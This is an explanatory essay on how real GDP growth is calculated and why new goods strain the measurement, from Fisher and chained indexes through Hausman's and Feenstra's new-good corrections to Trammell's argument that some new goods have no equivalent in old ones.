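# Can Economic Statistics Measure an Economy Made of Goods That Do Not Yet Exist?

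## How output growth is calculated and where new goods enter

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Real GDP is an index of the quantity of those goods and services, with price changes removed. Headlines that an economy "grew by 2%" and forecasts that advanced artificial intelligence will bring growth of 30% a year both refer to real GDP. Quantities of different goods, such as bread and computers, can't be added directly, so statisticians use prices to convert them into values that can. When they compare two years, a good that nobody could buy in the earlier year has no price for that year. Such goods make up a small part of the economy from one year to the next. Over a century, or over a few years of very fast invention, they may make up most of it, which makes it unclear what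 a growth figure means.

### Turning money into quantities

Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US national accounts. Its *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025) puts US nominal GDP for 2024 at $29,298.0 billion, of which consumer spending made up $19,896.0 billion. A nominal figure can double because the economy makes twice as much or because everything costs twice as much. Real measures, as BEA (2026) defines them, remove the effects of price change, and the agency obtains most of them by dividing a nominal value by a price index, called the deflator. If spending on a category is $14 and its price index is 112, against 100 in the reference year, real spending is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50.

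Deflation is easy when all prices change at the same rate and all quantities do too. The Cold Takes blog post *What is Economic Growth?* describes an imaginary island that produces only rice and beans. The value of output rises 1.8-fold in a year while both prices rise 1.5-fold, so real growth is 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2, or 20%. Counting servings gives the same result, since production of each food rose from 10,000 servings to 12,000. Because both crops grew by 20%, any choice of weights would give the same answer.

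Now let the quantities and prices move apart. Take an economy that makes only bread and computers:

| | Loaves | Price of a loaf | Computers | Price of a computer | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | $1 | 1 | $10 | $20 |
| Year 2 | 10 | $1 | 10 | $1 | $20 |

Nominal GDP is $20 in both years. At year 1 prices, the second year's output is worth $110 ($10 of bread plus $100 of computers) and the first year's is worth $20, a ratio of 5.5, or 450% growth. At year 2 prices, the second year's output is worth $20 and the first year's is worth $11, a ratio of 1.82, or 82% growth. Economists call the old-price calculation a Laspeyres index and the new-price calculation a Paasche index.

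Neither result is a mistake. Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts* calls real GDP an "analytic concept" in a note. One could in principle observe nominal GDP by adding up every sale, but the total quantity of apples and oranges depends on how one weights them. Each year's prices are equally valid as weights, so US statisticians take the geometric mean of the two ratios, which is the square root of their product. Here that is the square root of 10, about 3.16, so growth is about 216%. This is the Fisher index, named after the economist Irving Fisher. Since nominal spending stayed at $20 while the quantity index rose 3.16-fold, the deflator must have fallen by about 68%.

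The example is extreme on purpose. In the illustration in BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), where the prices of apples and oranges shift more gently, the two calculations give 20% and 6%, and the Fisher index gives 12.7%. The less relative prices move between the two dates, the closer the answers lie, and over a very short interval they merge into a single rule. Philip Trammell, a researcher at the group Epoch AI, builds much of his criticism of GDP on it. For consumption goods, Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes it as

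g = Σ σᵢgᵢ

where g is real growth, gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is that good's share of all spending. If a good takes 20% of spending, a 1% increase in its quantity adds 0.2% to the total. The version of the index that applies this rule at every instant has the name Divisia index, and the glossary from the Brookings Institution (2018) describes the official indexes as practical approximations to it. In the bread-and-computers economy, computers take half of spending in both years. If they took half at every moment in between, the rule would compound to exactly the square root of 10, the Fisher answer. Someone who applied it in one leap, taking half of the 900% rise in computers, would land back on 450%.

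A very fast-growing good can add almost nothing to total growth if its share of spending is small. If a good takes 0.01% of spending and its quantity doubles within a year, it adds about 0.01 percentage points to growth. The calculation weights goods by spending because a price is what buyers will give up for one more unit. For 1% more of a good, they would therefore pay about 1% of what they already spend on it.

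### Why the United States changed its method

Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. This method handled computers poorly. *Chain-weighting*, which Steindel wrote shortly before the change, illustrates the problem with an imaginary economy of potato chips and computers. Computer output doubles and computer prices halve every five years, while potato chip output grows slowly. The same quantities give real GDP growth between 1977 and 1992 of 253% at 1977 prices and 53% at 1992 prices.

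With a fixed base year, measured output could grow even when nothing of substance had changed. Steindel imagined a factory that switches from widgets to computers by turning a knob, at a time when the two sell for the same price. If computers were more expensive than widgets in the base year, measured output rises. Each time BEA moved the base year forward, it also revised past growth rates. The move from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered average growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points.

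Chain-weighting replaces a distant base year with a series of short comparisons. BEA calculates growth between neighbouring years with the Fisher formula, which uses both years' prices, and multiplies the yearly results together. In a 2002 letter for the San Francisco Fed, the economist Charles Jones compared the two methods for 1998 and reported growth of 6.6% at 1992 prices and just under 4% with chained weights. He illustrated the gap with a hypothetical economy in which people always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. If computer output rises 10% a year and orange output stays flat, chained growth is 5% every year. With fixed prices, growth rises towards 10% because oranges' weight in the total shrinks towards zero, even though people still spend half their income on them.

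With chaining, the real components no longer sum to real GDP, so dividing one chained figure by another does not give a true share, and Jones recommended using nominal shares instead. A chain can also give different totals for the same start and end points depending on the route between them, which economists call path dependence. The change to chaining was still an improvement for the statisticians' purpose, and IMF guidance likewise prefers the Fisher formula for yearly comparisons. But to compare neighbouring years, statisticians need the same goods to be on sale in both, or a way to handle goods sold in only one.

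### Goods with no earlier price

Measuring consumption would only require counting if shoppers always bought the same goods, as Klenow (2003) pointed out in *Measuring Consumption Growth*, but products come and go. Most prices for the US accounts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose collectors try to price the identical item each time. *How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases from Quality Change* (Groshen, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that from December 2013 to November 2014 the collectors found a match for 73% of items in the consumer price index. Another 22% were temporarily missing, such as a bathing suit in Milwaukee in December, and 5% were permanently discontinued. For about three-fifths of the discontinued items, staff found a close substitute and used its price directly. For the rest, they made a quality adjustment.

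Quality adjustment counts a better version of a good as a larger quantity of it at a lower price. Suppose a new $1,000 laptop replaces an older model that also sold for $1,000, and statisticians judge the new one to be worth 25% more. They record a price of $800 for the old quality and count each new laptop as 1.25 old ones. They can base this judgement on what an added feature cost the manufacturer, if the manufacturer knows it. If both models were on sale at the same time, they can use the ratio of their prices as the ratio of their qualities. They can also use a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic, such as memory or screen size, adds to the price. All three methods need an earlier good that has something in common with the new one. Groshen and colleagues note that the hedonic method requires a stable set of relevant characteristics, which rules it out for products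 like the smartphone that keep gaining new kinds of features.

The National Academies found no sharp line between a new good and an improved old one. But when a good is entirely new, some of the calculations become impossible. Suppose the economy in the table made ten loaves and no computers in year 1, and year 2 is unchanged. At year 2 prices, output grows from $10 to $20, or 100%. At year 1 prices, growth can't be calculated, because computers had no price that year. The share formula doesn't help either, because it uses the percentage growth in the quantity of computers, which is undefined when the starting quantity is zero.

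In outline, statisticians count spending on a new good immediately but leave the good out of the price comparison until later. Nominal GDP rises from $10 to $20. The deflator uses only goods with a price in both years. Here that is bread, whose price has not changed, so real growth is 100%. In effect, this is equivalent to assuming the computer was already available at $1. The result is odd compared with the original table, where the economy starts with a single $10 computer and measured growth is 216%. The economy that starts with no computers is poorer and reaches the same second year, yet its measured growth is only 100%.

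When the Bureau of Labor Statistics refreshes its sample of products, a new item can enter the price index without being compared to any previously priced good, and only its later price changes affect the index. The IMF urges statisticians to include new goods as soon as possible, since their prices may behave quite differently early on. Economists have long proposed using a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good, in place of the missing price from before it was sold, but the Bureau does not use such estimates in its published indexes.

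### Utility, and three claims about new goods

Economists describe what a growth figure ought to capture using utility, a score for how well off a basket of goods leaves a person. The score only ranks baskets by preference. A number twice as high does not mean twice the happiness. Utility from a good is bounded when even an unlimited amount of it yields only limited benefit. For example, the first loaf of bread each day helps a hungry family a great deal and the tenth hardly at all, and even a truckload would not raise their benefit past a certain point.

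Preferences are homothetic when people divide their budget in the same proportions however rich they are, so a person with ten times the income buys ten times as much of everything. Real people do not behave this way. Elon Musk, in Trammell's example, spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. Economists keep the assumption because it gives real growth an exact meaning. If everyone has the same homothetic preferences, and these stay fixed over time, there is a utility score that doubles whenever every quantity doubles. Buyers adjust their purchases until prices are in proportion to the benefit of one more unit, so a good's share of spending equals the percentage by which 1% more of that good raises the score. Adding up the effects of each good's growth gives the share-weighted formula. Growth of 10% then means that people are as well off as they would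 be with 10% more of everything they had before. Without those assumptions, the formula can still be calculated, but its result need not have this meaning.

People who distrust GDP because of new goods may have any of three complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Growth statistics miss some of the benefit of a new good when it first appears. In the example with no computer in the first year, the accounts leave out whatever buyers would have paid above $1. Groshen and colleagues estimated that new goods and imperfect quality adjustment together lower measured US growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year, with little change between 2000 and 2015. The estimate draws on earlier studies that involve a good deal of judgement, and it covers a period of fairly ordinary innovation. Trammell argues that if buyers have common, homothetic preferences, statisticians could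 in principle correct the omission by finding out what each buyer would have paid for those first units.

The claim that some new goods have no equivalent in old ones is about what people want, and it doesn't depend on how statistical agencies measure output. If bread can benefit a family only up to some limit, the family may already be so close to that limit that no number of extra loaves would make up for having no computer. In that case, no number of loaves would be worth as much to them as the new economy, so even the most careful survey could not find one.

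The remaining claim is that growth rates can mislead even when every price is recorded correctly. Suppose bread output grows by 5% a year. A new good appears at a price so high that almost nobody buys it, so the accounts miss almost none of the gain from its arrival. Later its price falls, it comes to account for half of all spending, and its output grows by 1% a year. Measured growth, which averages the two rates, falls to 3%, even though people have as much bread as they would have had without the new good, and they have the new good as well. Trammell calls this the "deep issue", as distinct from measurement problems, because it comes from averaging growth rates across goods when preferences are not homothetic.

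## The benefit missed when a new good arrives

The British economist John Hicks first proposed filling in a new good's missing earlier price with a reservation price, at which buyers would have chosen to buy none, in 1940. This invented price fits the facts, because buyers did buy none before the good arrived. *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) quotes and develops his proposal.

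The economy in the earlier example makes ten loaves at $1 in both years and, in year 2 only, ten computers at $1. If each extra dollar on the price of a computer reduces sales by one, sales reach zero at $11. If statisticians enter $11 as the computer price for year 1, output rises from $10 to $120 at year 1 prices, or 12-fold. At year 2 prices it doubles, as before. The Fisher index is the square root of 12 × 2, about 4.9, so growth is 390% rather than the 100% that official methods would give. It is also higher than the 216% for the economy that began with one computer at $10. The economy that started poorer now grows faster, as it should if both end up with the same output.

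The same demand curve gives the benefit in dollars. The buyer who valued a computer most would have paid almost $11 but paid $1, a gain of nearly $10, while the last buyer gained almost nothing. The total of these gains, called the consumer surplus, is the area of the triangle between the demand curve and the price, which is ½ × 10 × $10 = $50. The national accounts include the $10 that people spent on computers but not the $50 of consumer surplus.

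A small change in the price of an existing good alters only the last few purchases, which buyers were nearly indifferent about, whereas the arrival of a new good gives buyers the whole triangle of consumer surplus. Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, showed that if the list of goods in a country never changes, the loss from a tariff is on the order of the square of the tariff rate, so a 10% tariff costs roughly 1% of national income. If the tariff also keeps some goods out of the country, the loss can reach twice the tariff rate, or 20%. The French engineer Jules Dupuit had set out the basic economics 150 years earlier. Romer attributed the long neglect of the subject partly to the difficulty of the mathematics.

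Hicks's remedy is weak because nobody observes purchases near the reservation price. In the example, the straight-line demand curve implies that people buy ten computers at $1 and one at $10. A curve on which people always spend $10 on computers implies the same purchases at those two prices, but a very different surplus above $10. The straight line gives a surplus of 50 cents there. On the other curve, people keep buying some computers at any price, and the surplus above $10 is infinite.

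### Cereal and mobile phones

The economist Jerry Hausman did much to turn Hicks's idea into numerical estimates. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) studies a deliberately unpromising case, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989 alongside two other kinds of Cheerios. Hausman used 137 weeks of supermarket checkout data from seven American metropolitan areas. His model split the shopper's decision into how much cereal to buy, how to divide the spending between adult, child and family cereals, and which brand to pick within each group.

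Hausman estimated a reservation price of $7.14 a pound, about twice the average selling price of $3.48. The consumer surplus came to $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per American. But adding a third kind of Cheerios also let General Mills charge more for the other two, since some of the customers it lost by raising prices would switch to the new brand. Allowing for these higher prices lowered the gain to $66.8 million. About a quarter of cereal sales came from brands less than ten years old. If those brands resembled this one, he reasoned, the price index for cereal was too high by about 25%, or 20% after allowing for the higher prices of existing brands.

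Many economists found it hard to believe that a variation on Cheerios could be worth so much. Timothy Bresnahan made the strongest criticism, in a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, about how to tell a change in costs from a change in demand. If a shop raises its price because a product has become popular, sales hold up, and buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this, Hausman relied on price movements that a city shared with other cities, assuming these came from costs at the factory. But a national advertising campaign also moves prices in every city at once. If such campaigns mattered, the estimated demand curve is too steep and the estimated surplus too large. The data also contained no prices as high as $7.14, so the top of the curve is an extrapolation. Using a straight line from the observed price, Hausman got a reservation price between $5.55 and $5.94, which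 still leaves a considerable surplus.

Mobile phones are a more obvious case of a valuable new good, but the extrapolation is harder. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) uses prices and subscriber numbers from the thirty largest American metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. Hausman found that a 1% rise in price reduced subscribers by only about 0.5%. With demand this unresponsive, the area under his curve is infinite, just as it is when people always spend the same amount. He therefore counted only the area between the current price and the price in 1985, when the industry's data began. This gave a benefit of $49.8 billion a year, with a standard error of $22.6 billion. A straight-line demand curve gave $24.2 billion, about as much as Americans were spending on the service. Hausman thought this was too low, because demand was substantial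 even where monthly fees reached $125, and he settled on $31 billion to $50 billion.

Because of where he cut off the curve, the $49.8 billion represents a gain from price falls after 1985, when mobile phones were already on sale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could have recorded part of that gain by adding phones to the consumer price index early, but it added them in 1998, fifteen years after their launch. Hausman's 1997 paper put the resulting error in the price index for telecommunications at 2.37 percentage points a year. *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI* (Hausman 1999) gave a range of 0.8 to 1.9 points. Adding a new good late is therefore a separate problem from omitting the surplus above its launch price, and statisticians can fix the delay without estimating a reservation price.

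For the rest, Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, proposed that the Bureau routinely use the straight-line method. This method estimates the surplus as half of spending on the good, divided by its price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If people spend $10 billion on a good with an elasticity of 2, the estimated surplus is $2.5 billion. The estimate is a lower bound if the true demand curve flattens as the price falls, as it usually does.

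### Feenstra's correction

Estimating a separate demand curve for every new product would be a huge task. Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, avoided it in a study of American imports of six manufactured goods. His method needs only two numbers: the share of spending that goes to continuing goods, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily buyers switch between goods. If σ is 5, a 1% rise in the price of one good relative to another reduces relative purchases of it by about 5%.

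The derivation is short. Feenstra assumed that σ is the same for every pair of goods, so that the cheapest way of reaching a given level of well-being costs an amount proportional to

S^(1/(1−σ)), where S = Σ bᵢpᵢ^(1−σ).

Here pᵢ is the price of good i and bᵢ reflects how much people like it. Each good's share of spending is its own term in the sum divided by S. If continuing goods take a share λ of spending, their terms add up to λS. Without the new goods, the sum would have been λS instead of S. Dividing the cost with the new goods by the cost without them gives

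λ^(1/(σ−1)).

Statisticians calculate an ordinary price index for the continuing goods and multiply it by this factor. If some goods also disappear, they first divide λ by the continuing goods' share of spending in the earlier period.

If new goods account for 10% of spending, λ is 0.9. With a σ of 5, the factor is the fourth root of 0.9, and prices fall a further 2.6%. With a σ of 2, the factor is 0.9 itself, and prices fall a further 10%. The table compares Feenstra's correction with the gain that Hausman's straight line would give for the same goods. The middle columns express the same correction in two ways, since halving prices doubles real income.

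| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Further fall in prices | Gain in real income | Gain with a straight-line demand curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 1.1 | 65% | 187% | 5.1% |

As σ approaches 1, the gain in real income grows without limit, although new goods still take only 10% of spending. At σ = 1, people spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each good whatever its price, and no amount of other goods can make up for a missing one. The straight-line estimate stays modest even as σ nears 1. The spending share is easy to observe, so nearly all the uncertainty is about σ and the shape of the curve.

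The assumption that all goods are equally good substitutes is also strong. Honey-Nut Cheerios are a closer substitute for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios than shredded wheat is. When Hausman applied the constant-σ model to his cereal data, he got a surplus about three times as large as in his own model. Diewert and Feenstra made a similar comparison using sales of 19 varieties of frozen juice at a single store near Chicago. Two of the varieties appeared in the ninth month. They raised buyers' well-being by 0.83% under Feenstra's formula and by 0.13% under a more flexible model. Part of this sixfold difference came from the shape of the demand curves, and the rest arose because buyers' estimated price responsiveness was about three times as high in the flexible model. Diewert and Feenstra nevertheless consider Feenstra's method practical for statistical agencies and the flexible one much more difficult.

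### Estimates beyond single products

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), William Nordhaus avoided demand curves by studying new goods that provide an old service, lighting. Official price indexes followed the prices of lamps and fuels, but Nordhaus calculated the price of light, from candles and whale oil through gas lamps to fluorescent bulbs. In 1800, an ordinary worker needed more than five hours to earn enough to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light (a lumen is a unit of brightness). By 1992, it took less than half a second. He estimated that conventional methods overstated the rise in the price of light by about 3.6% a year, which compounds to roughly a thousandfold over two centuries.

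This error is much larger than any found for cereal, and it built up because each new lighting technology entered the index without being compared to the one before. But one can't assume the same error for the whole economy, because light takes a small share of spending and, unusually, a single physical unit captures most of what people want from it. For a telephone or an antibiotic, there is no older device whose output one could measure in the same units.

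*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2019) estimates the missed benefit for most of the American private sector. Creative destruction means a new producer displacing an old one with a better product. When an item disappears in this way, statisticians often assume that its quality-adjusted price moved in line with the prices of surviving items. But surviving items are mostly ones that nobody has just improved on, so the assumption misses the improvement.

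Aghion and colleagues applied Feenstra's logic to surviving business sites instead of continuing goods. If new producers make better or cheaper products, the surviving sites lose market share. For example, if their share falls by 1.5% in a year and σ is 4, missed growth is 1.5% divided by σ − 1, or 0.5%. Using census data for 1983 to 2013, the researchers estimated missed growth at a little over half a percentage point a year, most of it from creative destruction and less from additional varieties. A shop or factory is a rough proxy for a product, however, because an existing one can also launch new products. The estimate also depends on σ. Lowering it from 4 to 3 in the example would raise missed growth from 0.5% to 0.75%.

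None of these methods helps much with free goods. People spend nothing on a free app, so λ stays at 1 and Feenstra's formula gives no correction. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) instead values goods, including Facebook and smartphone cameras, through experiments that offer people money to give them up. In the Facebook experiment, participants chose between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum. The researchers enforced some of the choices, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The typical participant wanted around $40. The paper's 2019 version estimated that counting Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

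These valuations come from people who have used the good, which is an advantage over extrapolating a demand curve. But they are harder to interpret as the value of the good's existence. Someone who leaves Facebook for a month while all their friends stay loses something they would not have missed if Facebook had never existed. One also can't simply add up the answers for different goods, because a person might ask for little to give up either of two similar messaging apps but a lot to give up both.

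The benefit to buyers can also be estimated from profits. As Hausman pointed out, a company launches a product only if it expects to recover the cost, and the conditions that let it charge more than the product costs to make also leave buyers with a surplus. For a single seller with a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit, the consumer surplus is half the profit. *New Products*, by Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues, estimates profits from share prices. It uses announcements of new products by listed American companies from 2002 to 2021, excluding those that coincided with other news such as earnings or mergers. On the day of an announcement, the company's shares rose on average by about 0.29% more than the market's movement would have predicted. The paper infers future profits from these rises and uses a model of competition between companies to estimate the effects on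 rivals and customers.

In this version of the study, each year's new products brought gains worth 0.15% to 0.20% of GDP, about 60% of which went to producers. The top tenth of innovations accounted for over 85% of the total. Other versions report gains of up to 2.2% of GDP, more than ten times as much, so the figure is very uncertain. The method is biased downward because share prices react only to what investors did not already expect, and because the sample leaves out unlisted companies. It is also biased upward because the study kept only announcements that were followed by share price rises, and some of those rises will have been chance.

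### Has the omission grown?

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.3% a year over the following decade. Some commentators suspected that the faster growth had continued but that the statistics did not capture it, because so many new products were digital and free. Chad Syverson (2017) argued against this on several grounds in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*.

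The slowdown occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that produced or used more information technology. If growth had stayed at its earlier rate, the American economy would have produced about $3 trillion more a year, far more than published estimates of the surplus from internet-based technologies. For the industries that make and service digital technology to account for the missing output, their true growth would have to be several times the measured rate. Syverson also considered whether the missing output might show up in people's incomes, if companies were paying workers to make things that they then gave away. Measured national income had exceeded measured output, but the gap opened before the slowdown and reflected high profits more than high pay.

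An error of half a percentage point every year lowers measured growth equally in both decades, so it can't explain the difference between them. To explain the slowdown, the error would need to have grown by about 1.5 points, and there is little sign that it did. The estimate by Groshen and colleagues barely changed between 2000 and 2015, and Aghion and colleagues found at most a modest increase. The statistics also missed much of the benefit of earlier goods, such as electric light and mobile phones.

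Syverson's argument doesn't show that the omission is small over long periods. Half a percentage point a year compounds to about 65% over a century, and these estimates could be too low if demand for some of the new goods was as unresponsive to price as demand for mobile phones. The argument also concerns a period in which new goods arrived at a fairly steady pace. If they began to arrive many times faster, an error that had been roughly constant could become large within a few years.

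### Why the repair has to wait for the good

In principle, statisticians could recover much of what they miss, though even a perfect correction would leave what Trammell calls the deep issue. Most of the methods also need information that isn't available when a good is new. Hausman needed years of data on phone prices and subscriptions. Feenstra's formula requires the share of spending on new goods, which is zero until someone sells them, and an estimate of σ, which depends on observing how buyers respond to prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues need people who know what they would be giving up. Share prices provide the earliest estimate, on the day a company announces a product, but it is only investors' guess about future sales.

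Such guesses can be very wrong even for a product that already works. Hausman recounts that AT&T, which invented the mobile phone network, predicted at the time of its break-up in the 1980s that about 1 million Americans would subscribe to a mobile service in 1999. By the end of 1996, there were 42 million subscribers. An economist who had used AT&T's forecast to estimate the benefit of mobile phones would have underestimated the number of users by a factor of more than 40, and would still have had to guess what each was willing to pay.

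## Why some new goods have no equivalent in old ones

Better information would have solved the problem with AT&T's forecast. But for some new goods, there may be no sum of money that would make up for going without them. People could spend the money only on goods that already existed, and more of those might not be an adequate substitute.

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that the benefit from horses approaches an upper limit as their number grows. A middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. If so, anyone who measures consumption in both societies as a single quantity must conclude either that the American's consumption is worth more than infinitely many horses or that the Horde's consumption is worth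 nothing.

People today would much prefer a modern basket of goods to its measured equivalent in the goods of Italy in 1500. Many economists conclude that the statistics have overstated inflation, and that the true equivalent is a larger number of Italian baskets. Trammell calls this "the common mistake", because it assumes that some number of Italian baskets would be enough.

In a passage that Trammell quotes, William Nordhaus, who traced the price of light, suggests finding that number by estimating a "reservation income." This is the income without the new good that people would find just as attractive as their actual income with it. The method works for a loaf of bread twice the size of the old one, since anyone who can't get the new loaf can buy two old ones. It fails if the new good makes people better off than any quantity of old goods could, because then no such income exists.

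Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, is the usual real-life example. Trammell and Jones (2026) use him in *When GDP Misleads* to motivate their criticism of GDP. His fortune was about 0.6% of British national income, according to a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. He died of an infection in 1836, aged 58. According to DeLong (1998) in *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?*, less than $10 of antibiotics and fifteen minutes of a nurse's time could have cured it. A larger fortune would not have saved him, because antibiotics did not go on sale for another century.

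### A worked example

Suppose that c units of a good give a person c/(1 + c) units of well-being, and that total well-being is the sum across goods. The first horse gives ½, the second adds only ⅙, and no number of horses gives as much as 1. Each person has an income of $4, and a horse costs $1. People can buy fractions of a horse, for instance by sharing one. When only horses are on sale, each person buys four and has a well-being of 0.8.

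Phones then go on sale, and the same formula gives their benefit. Their price starts at $25 and falls to $1, while incomes and the price of a horse stay the same.

| Price of a phone | Horses bought | Phones bought | Well-being | Horses alone that would match it | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 1.00 |
| $16 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 4.25 | 1.05 |
| $9 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 6 | 1.24 |
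| $4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | no number | 1.79 |
| $1 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | no number | 3.65 |

When phones cost $1, people have two of each good and get ⅔ from each, so their well-being is 1.33, which is above the ceiling of 1 for horses alone.

The size of this gain depends on how we measure it. At the new prices, someone could regain the old well-being of 0.8 by buying two-thirds of a horse and two-thirds of a phone for $1.33. That is a third of their income, so in new-era terms the gain is threefold. A continuously chained index gives a 3.65-fold gain. With incomes and the price of horses fixed, the index grows at each moment by the phone's share of spending times the percentage fall in its price. Adding up these contributions as the phone's price falls from $25 to $1 gives 3 ln 3 − 2, or about 1.30, and e raised to that power is 3.65. In old-era terms, the gain is infinite because people can buy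 only horses, and no income would buy enough of them to match the new well-being.

The phone's reservation price is nevertheless finite. For someone with four horses, the marginal benefit of horses is 1/(1 + 4)², or 1/25, per horse, while the marginal benefit of phones starts at 1 per phone. They would start buying phones at any price below 25 horses. Statisticians who knew this price could use it in place of the missing one, as Hicks proposed. But it applies only to the first small fraction of a phone and to a person with four horses. Someone with 99 horses would initially give them up at a rate of 10,000 per phone. Each extra horse makes further horses less valuable, so compensating people with horses becomes less effective as they receive more.

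The same asymmetry appears between what people would pay to keep a good and what they would accept to give it up. People with $4 would pay at most $2.67 to keep the right to buy phones at $1, but no sum would persuade them to give up that right permanently if they could buy only horses instead. The Facebook experiment produced a modest figure partly because participants, unlike Rothschild, could spend the money on other modern goods.

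Compensation also becomes impossible only if the new good is cheap enough. At $9 a phone, people are as well off as they would be with six horses. The number of horses needed rises without limit as the price falls toward $4, where well-being reaches 1.

### How money-metric utility becomes infinite

Economists often measure well-being by money-metric utility, the income a person would need to reach a given level of well-being at one fixed set of prices. In the example, money-metric utility at horse-era prices starts at $4, reaches $6 when phones cost $9, and is infinite once phones cost $4. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, asks whether you would choose to live 200 years ago if you could have as large a budget as you liked. If you would refuse, he argues, the change in your money-metric utility over those 200 years is infinite.

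This can happen without any sudden improvement in people's lives. In Horii's model, a constant number of new goods arrives each year and each offers a limited benefit. Well-being eventually rises by the same amount every year. Money-metric utility grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite after a finite time. If it grows at a rate m to begin with, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between goods (below 1 in this model), then after t years it has multiplied by

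(1 − m(1 − ε)t/ε)^(−ε/(1−ε)).

With m at 2% a year and ε at 0.5, this simplifies to 1/(1 − 0.02t). Money-metric utility doubles in 25 years, is five times as high after 40 and fifty times as high after 49, and becomes infinite after 50. With ε at 0.8, it becomes infinite after 200 years. People's well-being rises steadily throughout, including in the final year. Money-metric utility becomes infinite then because well-being has reached the most that the goods of the starting year could ever have provided.

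An infinite result therefore means that the goods of the starting year can't serve as a unit of measurement for the later one. It doesn't imply that people are infinitely happy, or even that their lives have changed beyond recognition.

### Why standard growth models miss this

Trammell also argues in a paper that growth models typically treat larger quantities of existing products as equivalent to new products, and therefore understate the benefits of growth (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Growth models and new goods*, 2023).

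The equivalence comes from a formula that economists have used to add new products to growth models since a 1990 paper by Paul Romer. For horses and phones, one version defines total consumption as

C = (√h + √p)²,

where h is the number of horses and p the number of phones. Two of each gives a C of 8. Without phones, C is simply the number of horses, so eight horses are exactly as good as two horses and two phones. However many phones someone has, there is always a number of horses that would do instead.

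The elasticity of substitution in this formula is 2. When it is above 1, economists call the goods gross substitutes, and enough of some goods makes up for having none of the others. Feenstra's correction is also finite because the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 2 and half of spending on phones, the correction implies that the arrival of phones doubled real income, which matches the eight horses.

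When the elasticity is below 1, the goods are gross complements. Having more of one makes people shift spending towards the other, and past some point more horses can't replace the phones. Trammell points out that the basic theory of consumer choice doesn't include the assumption that people restricted to some of the goods can become as well off as people who can buy all of them. Growth theorists add it when they choose the formula.

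The assumption is attractive partly because it makes models easier to solve. Inventors in these models usually earn profits by charging more than their products cost to make. Horii notes that a seller with no competitors and an elasticity below 1 would want to raise the price without limit, because each increase brings in more revenue. An elasticity above 1 avoids this problem, but that does not show that people would accept enough horses in place of modern medicine.

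### A growing range of products

Trammell's alternative formula depends on two quantities: total consumption, C, and the range of products on sale, L. If all products cost the same and people can afford a worthwhile amount of each, they spread their spending evenly and consume C/L of every product. Their well-being is

U = L × [1 − (C/L)^(1−γ)]/(γ − 1),

where γ, which is greater than 1, measures how quickly people tire of having more of the same product. The part after the multiplication sign is the benefit from a single product. As consumption grows with a fixed range of products, well-being approaches a ceiling of L/(γ − 1). New products raise the ceiling.

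If γ is 2, the formula becomes L × (1 − L/C). When the range of products, L, is 1 and consumption, C, is 4, well-being is 0.75. Multiplying consumption by a thousand, with no new products, raises it to just under 1. Doubling both consumption and the range of products instead raises it to 1.5. The elasticity of substitution is 1/γ, or 1/2, which is below 1, so the products are complements.

This changes the long-run value of economic growth. If well-being depends only on total consumption and people are already near a fixed ceiling, further growth can do little for them. Trammell and Jones calculate that, with a bounded utility function, consumption growth of 2% a year since 1940 would roughly double American well-being, and that even explosive growth would add little. But if the range of products can keep growing, well-being per person can grow without limit.

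A growing range of products also affects how much people should save. With γ at 2, tripling a person's spending today cuts the benefit of one more dollar to a ninth. If the range of products also triples by the time people are three times richer, an extra dollar is worth as much to them as it is now. It can then be highly valuable both to redistribute from rich to poor today and to save for a richer future or prevent climate damage in it. The usual models make it hard to justify both. Trammell also thinks new products weaken Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that growth will lead people to spend more on preventing human extinction because they will run out of other worthwhile things to buy.

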